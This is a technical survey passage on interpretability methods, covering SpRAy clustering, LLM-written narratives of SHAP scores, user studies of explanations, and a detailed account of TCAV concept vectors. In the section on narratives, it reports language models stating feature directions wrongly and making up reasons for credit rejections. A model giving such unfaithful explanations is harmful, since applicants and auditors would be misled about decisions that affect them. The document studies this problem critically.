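About a fifth of the horse photos had a line of text in the corner naming the source. When the researchers cut this text out, the classifier's "horse" prediction became much weaker. When they pasted some onto a photo of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The deep network they trained on the same photos relied on the horse and rider, and removing the text hardly affected its prediction.

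The deep network had a different flaw. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photos at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed the problem when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and noticed it only after SpRAy showed that the aeroplane maps fell into distinct groups. This is good evidence that clustering can reveal things that a person inspecting heatmaps will miss.

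However, SpRAy groups photos by where the scores lie in the image. Among the four horse strategies, the single concept "source tag" therefore came out as two clusters, one for each photo format. Both of SpRAy's discoveries were artefacts that tend to occur in the same place, and it would probably do worse with stripes, which can be anywhere in a photo. The clusters also have no names, so somebody had to look at the photos in each group and recognise the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the method semi-automated for this reason.

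Clusters of feature scores are easier to interpret for tables, because each score belongs to a named column. Lundberg and colleagues grouped the people in the mortality data by their SHAP scores and found groups with similar risks for similar reasons. A reader can see those reasons directly in each group's scores.

### Narratives written from scores

Another option is to have a language model explain a table of SHAP scores in prose, as *NEURON* (2026) does for clinical predictions. In 30 repeated runs, *NEURON* compared these narratives with the raw scores on criteria meant to reflect what people want from an explanation. The narratives scored 0.807 overall, against 0.558 for the raw SHAP output. The gap was much wider on "sensemaking", at 0.793 to 0.270. The features mentioned in the narratives accounted for 94% of the total SHAP scores, so the text left out little, but this figure doesn't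 measure how much the text added.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked what several language models wrote about adverse decisions in areas such as credit and employment. Every model stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset, and more expensive models tended to be more faithful. Most ranking mistakes were fairly harmless, since 82% of them only reordered the correct top three features.

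Mistakes about direction were more serious. On a German credit dataset, 43% of them involved three facts that sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". The language models had followed common assumptions about credit instead of the scores. An applicant who read such a narrative would try to fix something that had helped. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support the rejection, a model sometimes made up a reason. The feature values that trigger these errors are more common in some social groups than in others, so the errors are too.

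Software can catch some of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative. The system compares them with the SHAP table and sends any corrections back to the model that wrote the text. This should catch the claim that a missing checking account hurt the applicant. It's less suited to catching the claim that a missing account "suggests financial instability", because the SHAP table has no entry to compare it with.

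*DISSOLVR* (2026), which predicts how well chemicals dissolve, uses a test similar to the randomised-weights check for saliency maps. It replaces the trained model with a randomly initialised one, keeps the prompt template the same, and compares the narratives that a language model writes for each in 30 cases. The narratives agreed very little, so the language model was not just repeating general chemistry. The paper concludes that the narratives are "strictly faithful" to the evidence, but that claim is too strong because they can still include reasons that the scores do not support.

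### What readers made of the summaries

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews of about half an hour. The experts acted as a bank's legal adviser in a case where a model had rejected a loan application. Each saw a global SHAP plot and two of three local explanations: SHAP scores for the applicant, examples of similar applicants with a different outcome, and if-then rules.

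The global plot did not help the experts understand the decision. They wanted information about the individual customer, and one suspected that the plot was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from savings to a checking account would improve the applicant's chances. The experts preferred local explanations, but some found the local SHAP plot confusing, and there were suggestions to replace it with plain text. With nine participants, the study can show what kinds of objection experts raise but not how common they are. A global summary was also unlikely to explain one person's rejection, so the experts' criticism doesn't show that it would be useless to someone auditing the model.

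Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) found that laypeople reacted differently in an online experiment, reported in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*. They recruited 50 people and analysed the answers of 49. Each participant saw five explanations of a predicted risk of heart disease. One listed the features with positive SHAP scores, two gave only the decision-tree rule that applied to the patient, and two gave all the rules for "high risk" and indicated which one applied. Participants rated each explanation and ticked the features they thought the model had used. The error is the share of features they got wrong.

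| Explanation | Rated understandability (0 to 1) | Error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Local SHAP list | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Local rule, easy | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Local rule, hard | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| All rules, easy | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| All rules, hard | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The ratings for local and global rules did not differ significantly, but participants made significantly more errors with the global ones. In a cluster analysis, 38 people rated the global rules as the most understandable and 11 preferred the local ones, but both groups made more errors with the global rules.

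The errors should be interpreted with some caution. The correct answer for a global explanation was every feature in the tree, so a participant who ticked only the features that mattered for this patient would have lost marks. The SHAP list always came first, which may have lowered its ratings. The list also left out the sizes of the scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about SHAP plots.

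Readers' preference for prose was much clearer in a study of fake product reviews. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people six reviews each. Each review had two explanations side by side, one that highlighted words and one written in prose by ChatGPT. Participants compared them on six scales, from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (prose much better). Average scores ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction, with effect sizes between 0.66 and 1.29 standard deviations, most of them large by the usual conventions. But the scales were not very distinct. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so the results are closer to one strong general preference than to six separate advantages.

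The two explanations also described different models. The highlighted words came from a specialised fake-review classifier. ChatGPT classified the reviews itself and then justified its answers, following instructions based on interviews about how people spot fakes. The final prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation. Naveed and colleagues did not measure whether the narratives were faithful or whether they led to better decisions, and acknowledge both limits. The narratives may not be faithful because, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate access to information about how it reached that answer.

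Participants often found the highlighting arbitrary, and one asked for a short note beside the highlighted words explaining why they were relevant. The classifier's scores don't contain that information. Whoever writes the note has to propose a concept the words share, such as "sounds like an advert", and then check separately whether the classifier responds to it.

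## How does a concept become a vector, and how is its influence tested?

A user who suspects that a network relies on stripes can check this with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced. TCAV turns a set of example pictures into a direction in latent space, then measures how a class logit changes with a small step in that direction.

### From examples to a vector

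The user first collects a probe dataset of pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't. For "striped", the first group might contain striped shirts, fences and awnings, and the second is usually a random selection of photos. The user then picks a layer, runs both groups through the network up to that layer, and records the activations. For a convolutional layer, the software flattens each picture's feature maps into one long list of numbers. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of this list as 100,352 for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network.

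The next step is to fit a linear classifier to the activations by choosing weights w and an offset b so that, as far as possible, w·a + b is positive when the activation a comes from a concept example and negative otherwise. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), the original software fits a linear support vector machine by default and also offers logistic regression.

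The activations for which w·a + b = 0 form the classifier's boundary. The concept vector, or CAV, is perpendicular to this boundary, has length 1 and points toward the side with the concept examples. A step along the CAV raises the classifier's output more than a step of the same length in any other direction, and a step parallel to the boundary leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose a layer has only two units and the boundary is the line 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 2. The concept vector is then (0.8, 0.6). A picture with activation (3, 2) has a reading of 3.6, so it falls on the striped side. A picture with activation (1, 1) has a reading of 1.4 and falls on the other side.

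To check whether such a vector matched its intended concept, Kim and colleagues sorted new pictures by how closely their activations aligned with it. The top three pictures of stripes for a "CEO" vector showed pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for a "model women" vector showed women wearing neckties. Sorting can also reveal an unintended property that the example pictures share.

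### From a vector to a score

If h(a) is the zebra logit as a function of the activation a, and v is the concept vector, the concept sensitivity of a photo x is:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) has one entry for each unit of the layer and generally differs from photo to photo. Here are five zebra photos with the concept vector (0.8, 0.6):

| Photo | Gradient of the zebra logit | Calculation | Sensitivity |
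|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) | 1.0 |
| 5 | (0.5, −1) | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) | −0.2 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. A score near 1 means a small step towards "striped" raises the logit for almost every zebra photo, and a score near 0.5 means the effect has no consistent sign.

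The procedure works for any model with gradients. Wenkmann and Garreau applied it to a network that predicts income from census data, with "female" as a concept. They also applied it to CLIP, using the similarity between a zebra photo and the caption "a photo of a zebra" in place of a logit.

### Signs without sizes

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If the three positive values in the table were 0.01 each, the average sensitivity would fall from 0.4 to about −0.07, but the score would still be 0.6. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a score of 0 can mean either that the concept always counts against the class or that it has no effect, because the score counts only positive sensitivities.

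Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no value with a smooth one, Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets the curve's steepness. They do this mainly to make scores more reproducible, but it also makes the score depend on the size of each sensitivity. With α = 1, the five sensitivities in the table give a score of 0.64. If the positive ones shrink to 0.01, the score drops to 0.47.

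Because TCAV ignores the size of a concept's effect, it can make a network that has learned almost nothing look like one that relies on concepts. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared melanoma classifiers with a control trained on shuffled labels. The control's logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12 across images, against 2.1 to 3.4 for the real classifiers. Even so, the largest concept effect that TCAV found in the control was 83% of the median for the real classifiers. With a method that measures the change in the logit itself, the figure was 2%, but it rose to 47% when each classifier's effects were divided by the spread of its logits.

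The problem is worst at the last hidden layer. In ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, only a linear function, h(a) = w·a + b, separates this layer from the logits. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score here can only be 0 or 1. The gradient of h is w for every input, so every photo has the same sensitivity, w·v. If w is (2, −1), every zebra photo has a sensitivity of 1.0 and the score is 1. If w is (0.5, −1), every photo has a sensitivity of −0.2 and the score is 0. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 would get the same score of 1 as one with a sensitivity of 10.

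Aslam and colleagues use this result as a shortcut. They multiply w and v once instead of computing gradients for all the photos, though this gives a yes or no rather than a graded score. They propose using the last hidden layer in place of the four before it, because their measure of agreement between the scores was mostly above 0.75. That measure is 1 minus the average difference between two layers' scores, so an agreement of 0.75 could mean a score of 0.75 at the earlier layer and 1 at the last.

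Extreme scores are also common with standard software. Rahman and colleagues ran TCAV with the default settings in Captum, a library for explaining models, and 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that significant scores for the same concept and class sometimes indicate a positive influence at one layer of a network and a negative influence at another.

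### Encoded or used

TCAV provides two kinds of evidence, which Schnoor and colleagues use to answer separate questions. The linear classifier's accuracy shows whether a layer encodes the concept, meaning that the concept can be detected from the layer's activations. Concept sensitivity shows whether the network uses the concept to predict a class.

A network can encode a concept without using it. Suppose a classifier with the vector (0.8, 0.6) separates striped pictures from others perfectly, and the zebra logit is 0.6a₁ − 0.8a₂. The sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 for every photo, so a step towards "striped" does not change the zebra logit.

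If the classifier's accuracy on new examples is no better than chance, the vector doesn't represent the concept, and its sensitivities, however large, aren't evidence about the concept. The concept may still be present in the layer, because a curved boundary might separate examples that a flat one can't. Kim and colleagues therefore treat a layer's accuracy as a lower bound on what the network has learned there.

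Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet50 from scratch and computed vectors for texture concepts after every pass through the training data. The concept classifiers became more accurate as training went on, with sharp rises at the same points as the network's own accuracy. The concept "wave" ranked first among the textures in the first of the network's four blocks and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. The rising accuracies show only that the textures became easier to read from the activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest that the network also learns to use relevant concepts for its predictions, but testing this would have required measuring sensitivities.

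### The significance test

Any two groups of pictures yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues test whether each result could be due to chance. They typically fit the classifier 500 times, each time with a new batch of random pictures, and compute a TCAV score for each run. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. A Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses halves the significance threshold, for example from 0.05 to 0.025. If a concept fails the test, they discard the result.

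The test uses 0.5 because of symmetry. If both groups consist of random pictures, swapping them reverses the vector and the sign of every sensitivity. A score of 0.7 becomes 0.3, so the scores average 0.5 over many random pairs. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a variant that compares a concept's scores directly with the scores of such random concepts.

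For the zebra class, the test ruled out a high score for "dotted" at one layer of the image network GoogLeNet. In the results that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

A score can be statistically significant without being large. If 500 scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045, so the mean is more than four standard errors above 0.5. The concept easily passes the test, even though a step towards it raises the logit for barely more than half of the photos.

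The test also varies only the random pictures. If all the "striped" examples happen to show outdoor scenes, the vector may partly represent "outdoors", and this bias will recur in all 500 runs. Wenkmann and Garreau show that using more random pictures per run reduces the noise in the vector but not necessarily in the score.

### Relative concept vectors

Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To tell such concepts apart, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to separate one concept from the other, rather than from random pictures. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes the resulting relative vector as pointing from the activations of one concept to those of the other. The comparison group can also include several concepts. For example, "striped" pictures can be compared with all the dotted and meshed ones.

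A relative score may differ from an ordinary one. Suppose the vector from "dotted" to "striped" is (−0.6, 0.8). With the five gradients in the table above, the sensitivities are −0.6, 0.8, 1.4, −2.0 and −1.1, so the score is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for "striped" against random pictures. The two scores are compatible because a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit for most of the photos, while a step from dots towards stripes lowers it for most of them. Yeh and colleagues note that relative vectors are best for finding out which concept in a set matters most, not whether a concept matters at all.

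### What Kim and colleagues found

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers from the mid-2010s. Many results matched common sense. Red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". Because the researchers used relative vectors, the zebra result means stripes counted for more than the other textures they tried, such as dots and zigzags. Arms mattered for "dumbbell", which agreed with earlier work in which a computer-generated picture of what the network classified as a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

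Other results pointed to bias. Neither network had a class for gender or race, but "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a particular race, as other researchers had suspected from looking at images. The signal for race grew stronger towards the output, whereas textures had an effect in earlier layers. The apron result shows that moving along a direction computed from pictures of women raises the apron logit, but not which property of those pictures is responsible, because they may also differ from the comparison pictures in clothing or setting.

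The medical test involved a model that graded photos of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4. For level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For level 1, microaneurysms, which are typical of that level, had a high score, but so did a sign labelled HMA that doctors associate with level 2. The model also often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

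This explanation of the model's mistake is plausible, and an expert could understand and act on it. But it rests on one doctor's reading of the scores, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether reducing the model's reliance on HMA would stop the over-grading.

Networks trained to detect a known concept allow a stricter test of TCAV. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers, each to detect a single skin sign such as irregular pigmentation or visible blood vessels, using labels from another model. To pass, TCAV had to give the right sign the highest score in at least six of eight settings, and that score had to differ significantly from the scores for random vectors. It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. The five failures included all four vision transformers, a newer type of image network than those in the original experiments.

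### Averages instead of a classifier

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations for the concept pictures and subtract the average for the comparison pictures. If the concept pictures average (5, 4) and the comparison pictures average (1, 1), the difference is (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) arrive at this difference of means with PatternCAV, a method that predicts the activations from the concept label, the reverse of what the classifier does. They argue that the boundary that best separates two groups also reflects unrelated variation in the pictures, so the vector perpendicular to it may not align with the concept.

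FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, instead subtracts the mean of all the pictures from the mean of the concept pictures. In the example with two equally large groups, the overall mean is (3, 2.5) and the difference is (2, 1.5), which again gives (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. The two methods always give the same direction because the overall mean lies on the line between the two group means.

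Schmalwasser and colleagues found that FastCAV was on average 46.4 times as fast as fitting a support vector machine, and at most 63.6 times as fast. Their average times for ResNet50 and Inception-v3 imply ratios above 100, so the figure depends on how one averages. For one vision transformer, computing a vector took 1.1 seconds instead of 50.5. At that rate, the 500 vectors for a significance test would take about nine minutes instead of seven hours. FastCAV speeds up only the computation of the vectors, and the user still has to compute a gradient for every photo in the class.

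On the networks where both methods finished, FastCAV's vectors had an average cosine similarity of between 0.81 and 0.90 with the conventional ones, where 1 means the same direction. FastCAV also separated concept pictures from random ones about as accurately as the conventional method. The two methods provably agree only under strong assumptions, such as activations in each group following a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for dumbbells.

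### Regions instead of directions

Averages and linear classifiers both represent a concept as a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses four animals to show how this can fail. Suppose a two-unit layer places tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, so a linear final layer can classify them all. But no straight line can separate the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones (lions and cows). The difference of means gives no usable direction either, because both groups average about (0, 0).

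Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept by a region, which may consist of several separate clusters. They start from a density:

ρ(a) = average closeness of a to the concept examples − average closeness of a to the other examples

A kernel function measures how close two activations are, and its value typically falls as the distance between them grows. To find a concept's region of activation space efficiently, "Concept Activation Regions" fits a support vector classifier that uses the same kernel and can have a curved boundary. The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie inside that region.

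On networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, the curved classifiers recognised concepts more accurately than linear ones, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared each score with the share of a class that shows the concept according to human annotators:

| Dataset | Correlation of TCAR with annotations | Correlation of TCAV with annotations |
|---|---|---|
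| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

"Concept Activation Regions" concludes that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. However, the TCAR score doesn't involve the logit. It measures how often a class's activations lie in the concept's region, so it should match the concept annotations whenever the region is accurate. TCAV measures how the logit responds to the concept, which need not match how common the concept is in the class. For example, every zebra has stripes, but a network may not use them to recognise zebras.

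Crabbé and van der Schaar studied a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, based on data about 171,942 men. They tested whether its activations encoded the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. The grade was not an input, but their classifiers recognised it with 90% to 100% accuracy. They take this as evidence that the network rediscovered the grading system. However, doctors calculate the grade from two scores that the network did receive as inputs, so its activations could easily preserve the grade even if the prediction didn't depend on it.

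## How far can a concept vector be trusted?

Two analysts who test the same network for the same concept can get different answers because each draws different random images for the comparison group. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which changes the conclusion from a positive influence to none. Repeating the test makes this error easy to notice, but a concept vector can be perfectly repeatable and still point in the wrong direction or represent something other than the labeled concept.

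### Noise from the random pictures

Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept pictures fixed and study how much the vector varies between draws of N random pictures. They prove that, for logistic regression, the sum of the variances of the vector's entries falls in proportion to 1/N. In their tests on images, tables, text, and images combined with text, this sum fell at about the same rate for every method of computing the vector that they tried. The variance of a single photo's concept sensitivity falls equally fast, because the sensitivity is a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

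The TCAV score often remains unstable as N grows. In most of the experiments, its variance levelled off or barely changed. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to the jump at zero, since a photo counts toward the score only if its sensitivity is positive. A photo with a clearly positive sensitivity still counts when the vector changes slightly. But if the true sensitivity is zero, the measured value is positive in one run and negative in the next, even after more data has shrunk the measured values from ±0.1 to ±0.001.

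These unstable signs don't cancel out across a class, because all the photos share one vector. Suppose that of 100 zebra photos, 30 are firmly positive, 30 are firmly negative and 40 are borderline. If the signs of those 40 varied independently, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If they all flip together, the score is either 0.7 or 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

More pictures eventually give the sensitivity a stable sign unless its true value is exactly zero, but a tiny sensitivity may require many. If the noise from one picture is 100 times the true value, it takes 40,000 pictures to bring that value to two standard errors from zero.

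The 1/N result also leaves out the choice of concept pictures. Schnoor and colleagues let both groups vary and show that the difference of means has the covariance

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where n₁ is the number of random pictures, n₂ is the number of concept pictures, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the activations in each group. Suppose the total variance within each group is 1 and there are 50 concept pictures, about the average in Broden, a widely used collection. With 50 random pictures, the vector's variance is 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. With 5,000 random pictures, it is 0.0202. A hundredfold increase in the cheap pictures only halves the variance, and the rest will not go away without more examples of the concept.

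Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs of modest size to get a stable TCAV score, since the average of *s* independent scores has 1/*s* the variance of a single score. A stable vector matters more to someone who wants to remove a bias from the network, and for that they recommend putting all the random pictures into one run and using the difference of means.

### Smooth votes

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice to split the pictures between runs, because a vector computed from fewer pictures is noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They prefer to compute one vector from all the pictures and smooth the vote with the function Φ(αS) described earlier. Their main addition is a rule for choosing the steepness α.

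Suppose a single photo's sensitivity S follows a normal distribution over repeated draws of pictures, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If μ/τ = 0.4, the concept raises the logit on average, but the noise is two and a half times as large as the effect.

- **One vote.** It is positive with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.655, and its variance is 0.655 × 0.345 = 0.226.
- **Five averaged votes.** Each vector uses a fifth of the pictures, so its noise is √5 times as large and the ratio drops to 0.179. The mean is Φ(0.179) = 0.571 and the variance is 0.571 × 0.429 / 5 = 0.049.
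- **A calibrated smooth vote.** This sets α = 1/τ, so the score is Φ(S/τ). Its mean is Φ(0.4/√2) = 0.611 and its variance is about 0.078.
- **A smooth vote matched to the five votes.** Halving α to 1/(2τ) gives the same mean as the five votes, 0.571, with a variance of only 0.031.

"Calibrated" means the score is a probability. If every value of the true sensitivity μ is equally likely beforehand, Φ(S/τ) is the probability that μ is positive, given the measured sensitivity S. A single vote is overconfident by this standard because it is always 0 or 1, and the average of five votes is underconfident.

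Smoothing adds no information, though. The right answer here is 1, so always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25. The average squared error is 0.345 for one vote, 0.233 for five, 0.229 for the calibrated vote and 0.215 for the matched one. Those last three are hardly better than ignoring the data. With 25 times as many pictures, the ratio would rise from 0.4 to 2, and even a single hard vote would be right 98% of the time.

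For a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues calculate τ separately for each photo, because the gradients differ, and then average the smooth votes. They prove that the matched version never has a larger variance than averaged runs if the spread of the vector is known, though in practice the user has to estimate it. In a test on bird photos, the matched version had the lowest variance of the methods compared, and the ranking of concepts hardly changed.

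The calibrated score still doesn't measure how strong a concept's effect is. As the number of pictures grows, τ shrinks and the smooth vote becomes steeper, until it is almost the old yes-or-no vote. A tiny but precisely measured sensitivity then scores close to 1.

### A direction that cancels noise

A linear classifier is trained to separate examples as well as possible, so its vector may not align with the concept. Suppose a layer has two units. The first contains the sum of a signal and noise, where the signal is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for plain ones. The second contains only the same noise.

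| Picture | Noise | Activation (x₁, x₂) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, first | 3 | (4, 3) | 1 |
| Striped, second | −2 | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| Plain, first | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Plain, second | −2 | (−2, −2) | 0 |

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the noise, so the classifier learns the direction (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture changes only the first unit, so the concept moves activations along (1, 0). The difference of means is this direction: (1.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0).

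The error can reverse a TCAV score. If the zebra logit is x₁ + 2x₂, its gradient is (1, 2) for every photo. The sensitivity along the true stripe direction, (1, 0), is 1, so stripes raise the logit and the score should be 1. Along the erroneous vector, (1, −1), the sensitivity is −1, so the score is 0.

Pahde and colleagues prove that this happens more generally with logistic regression and support vector machines. The tilt is smaller if each unit also has its own noise. When the shared and separate noise have equal variance, their formula gives (1, −0.5) as the direction that best suppresses the noise. "Noise" here means anything unrelated to the concept, including other concepts such as brightness.

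To measure the tilt in real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept. They added timestamps to photos of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed one part of a computer-generated bird. The change in activation within each pair gave the concept's true direction. In the image network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the classifier's vector was, at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. However, the classifier's vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

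They then retrained networks to ignore the timestamp by penalising sensitivity along its concept vector. In VGG16, the difference of means cut the timestamp's share of a saliency map from 62% to 26%, while four kinds of linear classifier cut it only to between 54% and 60%. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, no vector lowered the share by more than three percentage points. The difference of means still improved these two networks' accuracy the most on test pictures that all carried the timestamp. ResNet18's accuracy on these pictures rose from 54% to 73%, compared with at most 60% for the classifiers' vectors, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 76%. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the timestamped pictures rose only from 55% to 61%, and the classifiers' vectors brought no improvement.

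The difference of means is a sensible default for measuring sensitivity, though Pahde and colleagues still suggest a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present. However, averaging cancels only noise that has the same mean in both groups, so if the striped pictures are also brighter on average, the difference of means will point partly towards "bright".

### Concepts that occur together

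*Explaining Explainability* calls two concepts entangled when the vector for one also responds to the other. It tests for this with Elements, a set of generated pictures containing shapes of various colours and textures. One network was trained on pictures in which colour, shape and texture were unrelated, a second on pictures in which all red shapes were triangles, and a third on pictures in which all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network, were slightly similar in the second, and were nearly identical in the third. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue".

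The second network had to recognise striped triangles of any colour, but "red" got a high TCAV score for this class, as did "striped" and "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, and the researchers conclude that it probably didn't use red and that the score was misleading.

This inference is plausible but not certain. The perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red to recognise a striped triangle. It could still have used red as extra evidence, since every red shape in its training data was a triangle. Either way, the TCAV score alone cannot separate the effect of "red" from that of "triangle".

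The recommended check is to compute the cosine similarity between each pair of concept vectors and compare it with what one would expect. If the vectors for "red" and "triangle" are similar, a high score for one concept may be due to the other.

### Layers and positions

The directions for "striped" at two different layers are unlikely to be exactly equivalent. *Explaining Explainability* calls two concept vectors consistent if adding the earlier one, after the layers in between, has exactly the same effect as adding the later one. The researchers prove that this requires those layers to compute a linear function, possibly plus one that repeats each time the earlier vector is added to its input, which is very unlikely in a trained network. In a ResNet-50, even a later vector optimised to match the earlier one left some error.

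The researchers measured how consistently a concept's TCAV score fell above or below the average for random concepts across a network's layers. Their agreement measure is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. For 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet-50, it averaged 0.87. In 14% of cases it was 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest. The corresponding figures for Elements were 0.84 and 23%.

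Results can differ between layers without any of them being wrong, because a step at each layer is a different change to the network. A claim such as "the network is sensitive to stripes" is therefore incomplete unless it names the layer. The researchers recommend testing several layers, which also makes it harder to report only the one that gives the expected answer.

A vector can also depend on position. A convolutional layer's activation has separate entries for each position in the image, so if all the example pictures show stripes on the left, the vector may mean "stripes on the left". To check, one can arrange the vector back into a grid and compute the length of the entries at each position. If the entries are (3, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, the lengths are 5 and 0, and nothing on the right affects the sensitivity. Roughly equal lengths across the grid suggest that the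 vector does not favour any position.

Researchers can also use concept vectors to study the effect of position. For a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", vectors for left-hand stripes had high TCAV scores, while the scores for right-hand stripes often did not differ significantly from chance. An ordinary "striped" vector would not have shown this difference.

### When the checks disagree

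*Explaining Explainability* applies these checks to a network that detects melanoma. Classifiers for the medical signs were only 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison group was random skin photos, and 60% to 75% accurate when it was photos that experts had marked as lacking the sign. The TCAV scores were similar in both cases and mostly agreed across layers. They also looked medically sensible, since irregular signs had high scores for malignant lesions.

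The similarity check was less reassuring. With the "absent" photos, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. The researchers conclude that these vectors do not represent their concepts and that their TCAV scores have no meaningful interpretation.

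The two vectors may be similar because both mostly represent "vessels present". If the comparison photos show no blood vessels, photos of regular and irregular vessels both differ from them by showing vessels. A relative vector between regular and irregular vessels would better test whether regularity matters. The case also shows that agreement across layers and with medical knowledge isn't enough to trust a concept vector, because weak or wrongly labelled vectors can produce both kinds of agreement.

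### Changing the probe dataset

Instead of collecting pictures, researchers can use a dataset in which people have already labelled concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier with two such datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and compared the results.

They first used a simple method to predict the classifier's output from the concept labels. For "hockey arena", the leading concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. They also used Network Dissection to label 123 units of the network, and 60 received very different labels with the two datasets. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

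The concept vectors differed too. For 32 concepts reasonably common in both datasets, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. Each vector still detected its concept well within its own dataset. Given a random picture with the concept and one without, the ADE20k vectors scored the one with the concept higher 92% of the time on average, and the Pascal vectors 88%.

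Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The way linear classifiers cancel noise may also contribute, since two classifiers can both detect a concept well while weighting different irrelevant units. Repeating the comparison with the difference of means would help separate these causes.

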